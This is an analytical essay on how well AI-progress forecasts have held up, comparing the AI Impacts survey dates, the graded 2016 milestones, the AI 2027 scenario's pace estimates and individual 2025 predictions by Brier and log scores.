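The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which each edition put the chance of HLMI at 50%:

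| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 18 |

For the latest edition, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 responses. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

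The forecast date depends heavily on the question. In the latest survey, the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. Read literally, the definitions don't allow this, since a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

Forecasts of the same milestone can differ depending on whether the question asks for a date or a probability. In 2016, researchers asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The first answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not HLMI arrives by 2056, while the second gets 0.49 if it does and 0.09 if it doesn't.

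The move from 2061 to 2042 shows that researchers' views changed, but there is no outcome yet to score either date against. As with the drift in Metaculus's median, the revision doesn't show that the earlier forecast was bad. If 2042 is about right, the 2016 respondents' date was about 19 years too late, but the recent respondents could equally be the ones who are wrong.

### How the 2016 milestones resolved

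The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing Python code and winning at StarCraft. For each, researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) graded the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, so he allowed a year for that and checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

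He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, against about nine that the forecasts implied. The Brier score was 0.21. He then tested what would have happened if the researchers had given different dates:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All waits 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| All waits 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| All waits 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| All waits 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
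| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right. Levermore takes the poor result for the shuffled dates as slight evidence that they also knew which areas would progress fastest. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because shuffling keeps the confident forecasts and attaches them to the wrong milestones. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who gives every milestone the same chance. With nine expected successes out of 32, that chance is 28%, and the forecaster would have scored about 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of the separate milestones barely improved on that score.

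Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, and suspected that this penalised the researchers unfairly. The rounding probably didn't matter, because drawing straight lines between their three dates and reading off the probability at five and a half years also gives a Brier score of about 0.22.

His verdicts matter more, because he thought the true number of milestones reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15, and the score was 0.19 before he changed his mind about two of them. With 32 related milestones, differences of a few hundredths could be luck. A repeat in mid-2027 would be more informative, because the 50% dates of 28 of the 32 milestones will have passed by then, even with the extra year. It still wouldn't show whether 2042 is a good forecast for HLMI.

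### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 describes how AI could develop from mid-2025 onwards. In the scenario, AI systems automate coding in early 2027, speed up AI research, and reach superintelligence within about a year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged the 2021 scenario "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, which is an impression rather than a score. AI 2027 contains many more numbers than the 2021 scenario.

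Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the numbers for 2025 in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They expressed the result as a pace of progress. In its simplest form, this is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

A pace of 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario projected a $500 billion valuation by June, two to three months later, but OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. The pace was therefore between a third and a half, and Lifland later gave it as 44%.

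The other results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, except perhaps for the largest single training run, whose size outsiders can only guess.

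Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's qualitative predictions and found most of them on pace. These grades have the weaknesses that Muehlhauser found in older forecasts. The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader objected that it never defined the word. Another reader thought the claim that bioweapon capabilities were on track overstated the evidence. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that one passage about training methods was already true when they published it.

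### Three averages of the same grades

The headline estimate is that events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories gives 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The averages differ because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. Suppose those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over four more categories, ran at half pace. The average over predictions would be 73%, but the average over the five categories would be 60%.

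Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because they are most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly. This reason is sensible, and they published both results, but the choice greatly affects the dates. If the pace stays constant, an event that the scenario puts t months after April 2025 will happen t/pace months after that date. The scenario's takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, spans all of 2027, or month 21 to month 33.

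| Average | Pace | Start of takeoff | End of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Headline | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The start of the takeoff moves by 11 months between the first row and the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect the pace to stay constant, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After allowing for this, they get a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

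### Two grades for one time horizon

METR's 80% time horizon moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, which contained an error. It moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the same model, chosen from simulations that reach a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, as the AI 2027 scenario does.

Correcting a mistake is reasonable, but readers in April 2025 saw only the erroneous curve. Letting a forecaster replace a published prediction with the model's corrected output gives them an advantage that no rival gets. It is fairest to score the published curve and show the corrected one beside it, and the February post reports both.

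Being on pace at the end of 2025 is also weak evidence about 2026, because these trajectories get steeper. The central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. A trajectory from the project's newer model, set to the same 2027 arrival, reaches about a work-year by then, which is about 17 times as long.

Even the lower of them, 120 hours by the end of December, looks out of reach. If Faisal's figure of 40 hours for the 50% horizon in November is right, the 80% horizon was shorter than that and would have to more than triple in six weeks. Grading this prediction in January 2027 would probably give a much lower pace than 1.04.

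### The August update

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They calculate that at 75% of that pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027.

Part of the increase comes from real changes, and the grade for a single indicator can evidently change within months. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland wrote that company valuations had caught up with the scenario a few months after he graded them at 44%, and that revenue had moved further ahead.

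But the August grading also covers a different set of predictions. It leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes the result a better measure of the current pace, but 65% and 75% aren't directly comparable. A clean comparison would require regrading the original 15 predictions.

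The update also lists misses. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the forecasters think they would have heard if this had happened. They also doubt that the leading companies have reached the level of security the scenario describes. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

### The dispute over research speed

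Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. For a scenario about AI that speeds up its own development, the most important number is arguably the "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI software research goes with AI's help. The February grade for uplift was only 17%.

Kokotajlo replied that the low grade comes mostly from the starting point. He and his coauthors now think uplift was lower when they wrote the scenario than they believed at the time. For example, if the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 over 2025, they might now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift would have grown by 0.2 as predicted, but its pace would be graded as zero because it only reached the scenario's starting value by the end of the year. One of the graders, replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's post, suggested that this arguably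 makes the grade too harsh.

A wrong starting value is still an error in the forecast, though the reply is right that growth and level are different things. If uplift has to reach a fixed level before AI takes over coding, starting lower makes the takeover happen later, even if uplift grows as fast as predicted.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure uplift well. In August Kokotajlo put the current speed-up in coding at 2, with something like a lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study, while Anthropic's staff had given an average of 4 in an internal survey. The simple model in the August update assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches about 20, when AI can replace human coders. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months,

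months remaining = 5 × log₂(19 / (current speed-up − 1))

A speed-up of 2 gives 21 months, or about May 2028. A speed-up of 4 gives 13 months and a speed-up of 1.04 gives 44, so the date could fall between September 2027 and spring 2030. If uplift got most of the weight, as the criticism implies it should, the overall grade would depend mainly on a guess.

### What a pace can and can't show

The AI Futures Project describes the grading as a way to improve its forecasts. The project writes down a detailed path, later checks whether events are following it, and adjusts the remaining dates for the pace so far. This method complements the project's statistical models and works reasonably well for that purpose. A detailed path also commits forecasters to claims that others can check, which most people who write about AI's future avoid.

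Comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario has serious gaps as a measure of forecasting skill. The scenario is a single path, and its authors never thought that path was certain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AGI when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

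They should therefore have expected a pace below 100% of the scenario's. If the superhuman coder arrives in mid-2030, as Lifland's median implied, instead of March 2027, the average pace will have been about 37%. The headline figure of 65% is between the two, so progress has been slower than the scenario predicted, but it is also an early sign that the median of Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, may be too late.

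A single path also can't represent unlikely events properly. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, although it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years.

The pace estimate also lacks a competing forecast for comparison. Suppose a second scenario had the same events at half the speed. If reality runs at 65% of AI 2027's pace, it runs at 1.3 times the slower scenario's pace, so the slower scenario is closer in ratio terms. At 75%, AI 2027 is closer. The two are equally close at 71%, which lies between the category average and the average over individual predictions, so the choice of average would determine which scenario is closer.

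A commenter on Second Thoughts also argued that AI 2027 is really two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that. Getting the first part right is weak evidence for the second, because many people who reject the leap also expected ordinary progress before it. Lifland thinks some evidence will distinguish the two views before the predicted leap, but that finding and interpreting it will take care.

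The AI 2027 authors chose the predictions, the categories and several of the measurements themselves. They have been open about this, and they published a grade well below 1. Still, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent institutions compare influential forecasting models with outcomes, and AI 2027 is an obvious candidate. An outside grader could start by committing now to weights for the 2027 predictions.

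### Scoring their stated dates

The authors also publish probabilities for dates, and those can receive a proper score. In August Halstead gave a 60% chance that an "automated coder" will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered these from the model's 70% and nearly 90% because the model seemed too confident. The table shows the log penalties for both, taking "nearly 90%" as 90%:

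| Arrival of the automated coder | Halstead | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Later or never | 1.61 | 2.30 |

His adjustment worsens his score by 0.15 if the event comes early and improves it by 0.69 if the event comes late. It improves his expected score as long as he thinks the late outcome is at least 22% as likely as the early one. A pace multiplier can't show this trade-off because it contains no probabilities.

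No one can calculate such a score fairly yet, because it requires each author's full distribution saved on a fixed date, review dates set in advance, and the cut-off for unresolved dates described earlier. Saved copies are essential because authors revise their forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Each version should keep its own score so that revisions don't hide earlier mistakes.

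The event also needs a resolution rule. An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Outsiders can't observe that preference, and the company may never have to make the choice. A panel of judges could vote on whether the milestone has been reached, as the Forecasting Research Institute plans for AGI. The scorer also has to distinguish the "superhuman coder" of the 2025 forecasts from the automated coder of 2026, which is a somewhat weaker milestone.

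The hardest problem is that, since August, the authors' forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. If a government intervenes, the forecast is void. Governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly, so these voids would bias the record against forecasts of early dates. Before August, some authors had assumed no slowdown and others hadn't considered the possibility, so it isn't clear which event their older forecasts refer to.

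A scorer could avoid this by also asking for the chance of a deliberate slowdown by each review date and the chance of the event if a slowdown happens. Combined with the current forecasts, these would give an unconditional forecast that always resolves. Comparing it with a baseline, such as a plain extrapolation of the time horizon with a threshold chosen in advance, would then show whether the detailed modelling improves accuracy.

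### Individual predictions for 2025

Many well-known people have also named dates in posts and interviews. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, collects some of these and judges the ones that have come due. Five of its 12 verdicts are:

| Prediction | Made in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | 2024 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLaughlin: 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize mathematics problem in 2025 | 2024 | False |
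| Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | 2025 | False "in the relevant sense" |
| An anonymous account: a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year | 2025 | False (the best was 37.2%) |
| Gary Marcus: no single system will solve more than four of a set list of hard tasks by the end of the year | 2025 | Correct |

Ten of the 12 predictions turned out false or probably false, and nine of those ten expected too much of AI. This seems to contradict the record on benchmarks, where results usually exceeded the central forecast. The difference probably comes from selection. Everyone in a survey answers the same questions, including people who expect nothing unusual, but those people rarely volunteer predictions. The compiler makes the same point and calls the collection a convenience sample. If only the most optimistic 5% of researchers posted forecasts,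 the collected forecasts would consistently be too optimistic even if the other 95% of researchers were right.

Only McLaughlin's prediction included a probability, so it is the only one that can be scored without guessing how confident its author was. His Brier score is 0.36. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for his own forecasts, a little better than always saying 50%. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts.

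The verdict can also depend on how a prediction is worded. The compiler marked Amodei's prediction false partly on the grounds that the number of lines written by AI isn't a relevant measure, but someone else might read "90% of the code" as a count of lines. Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By then METR had measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the longest 80% horizon on record was about three hours. His prediction was therefore right at a 50% success rate but wrong at 80%, and he hadn't specified which he meant.
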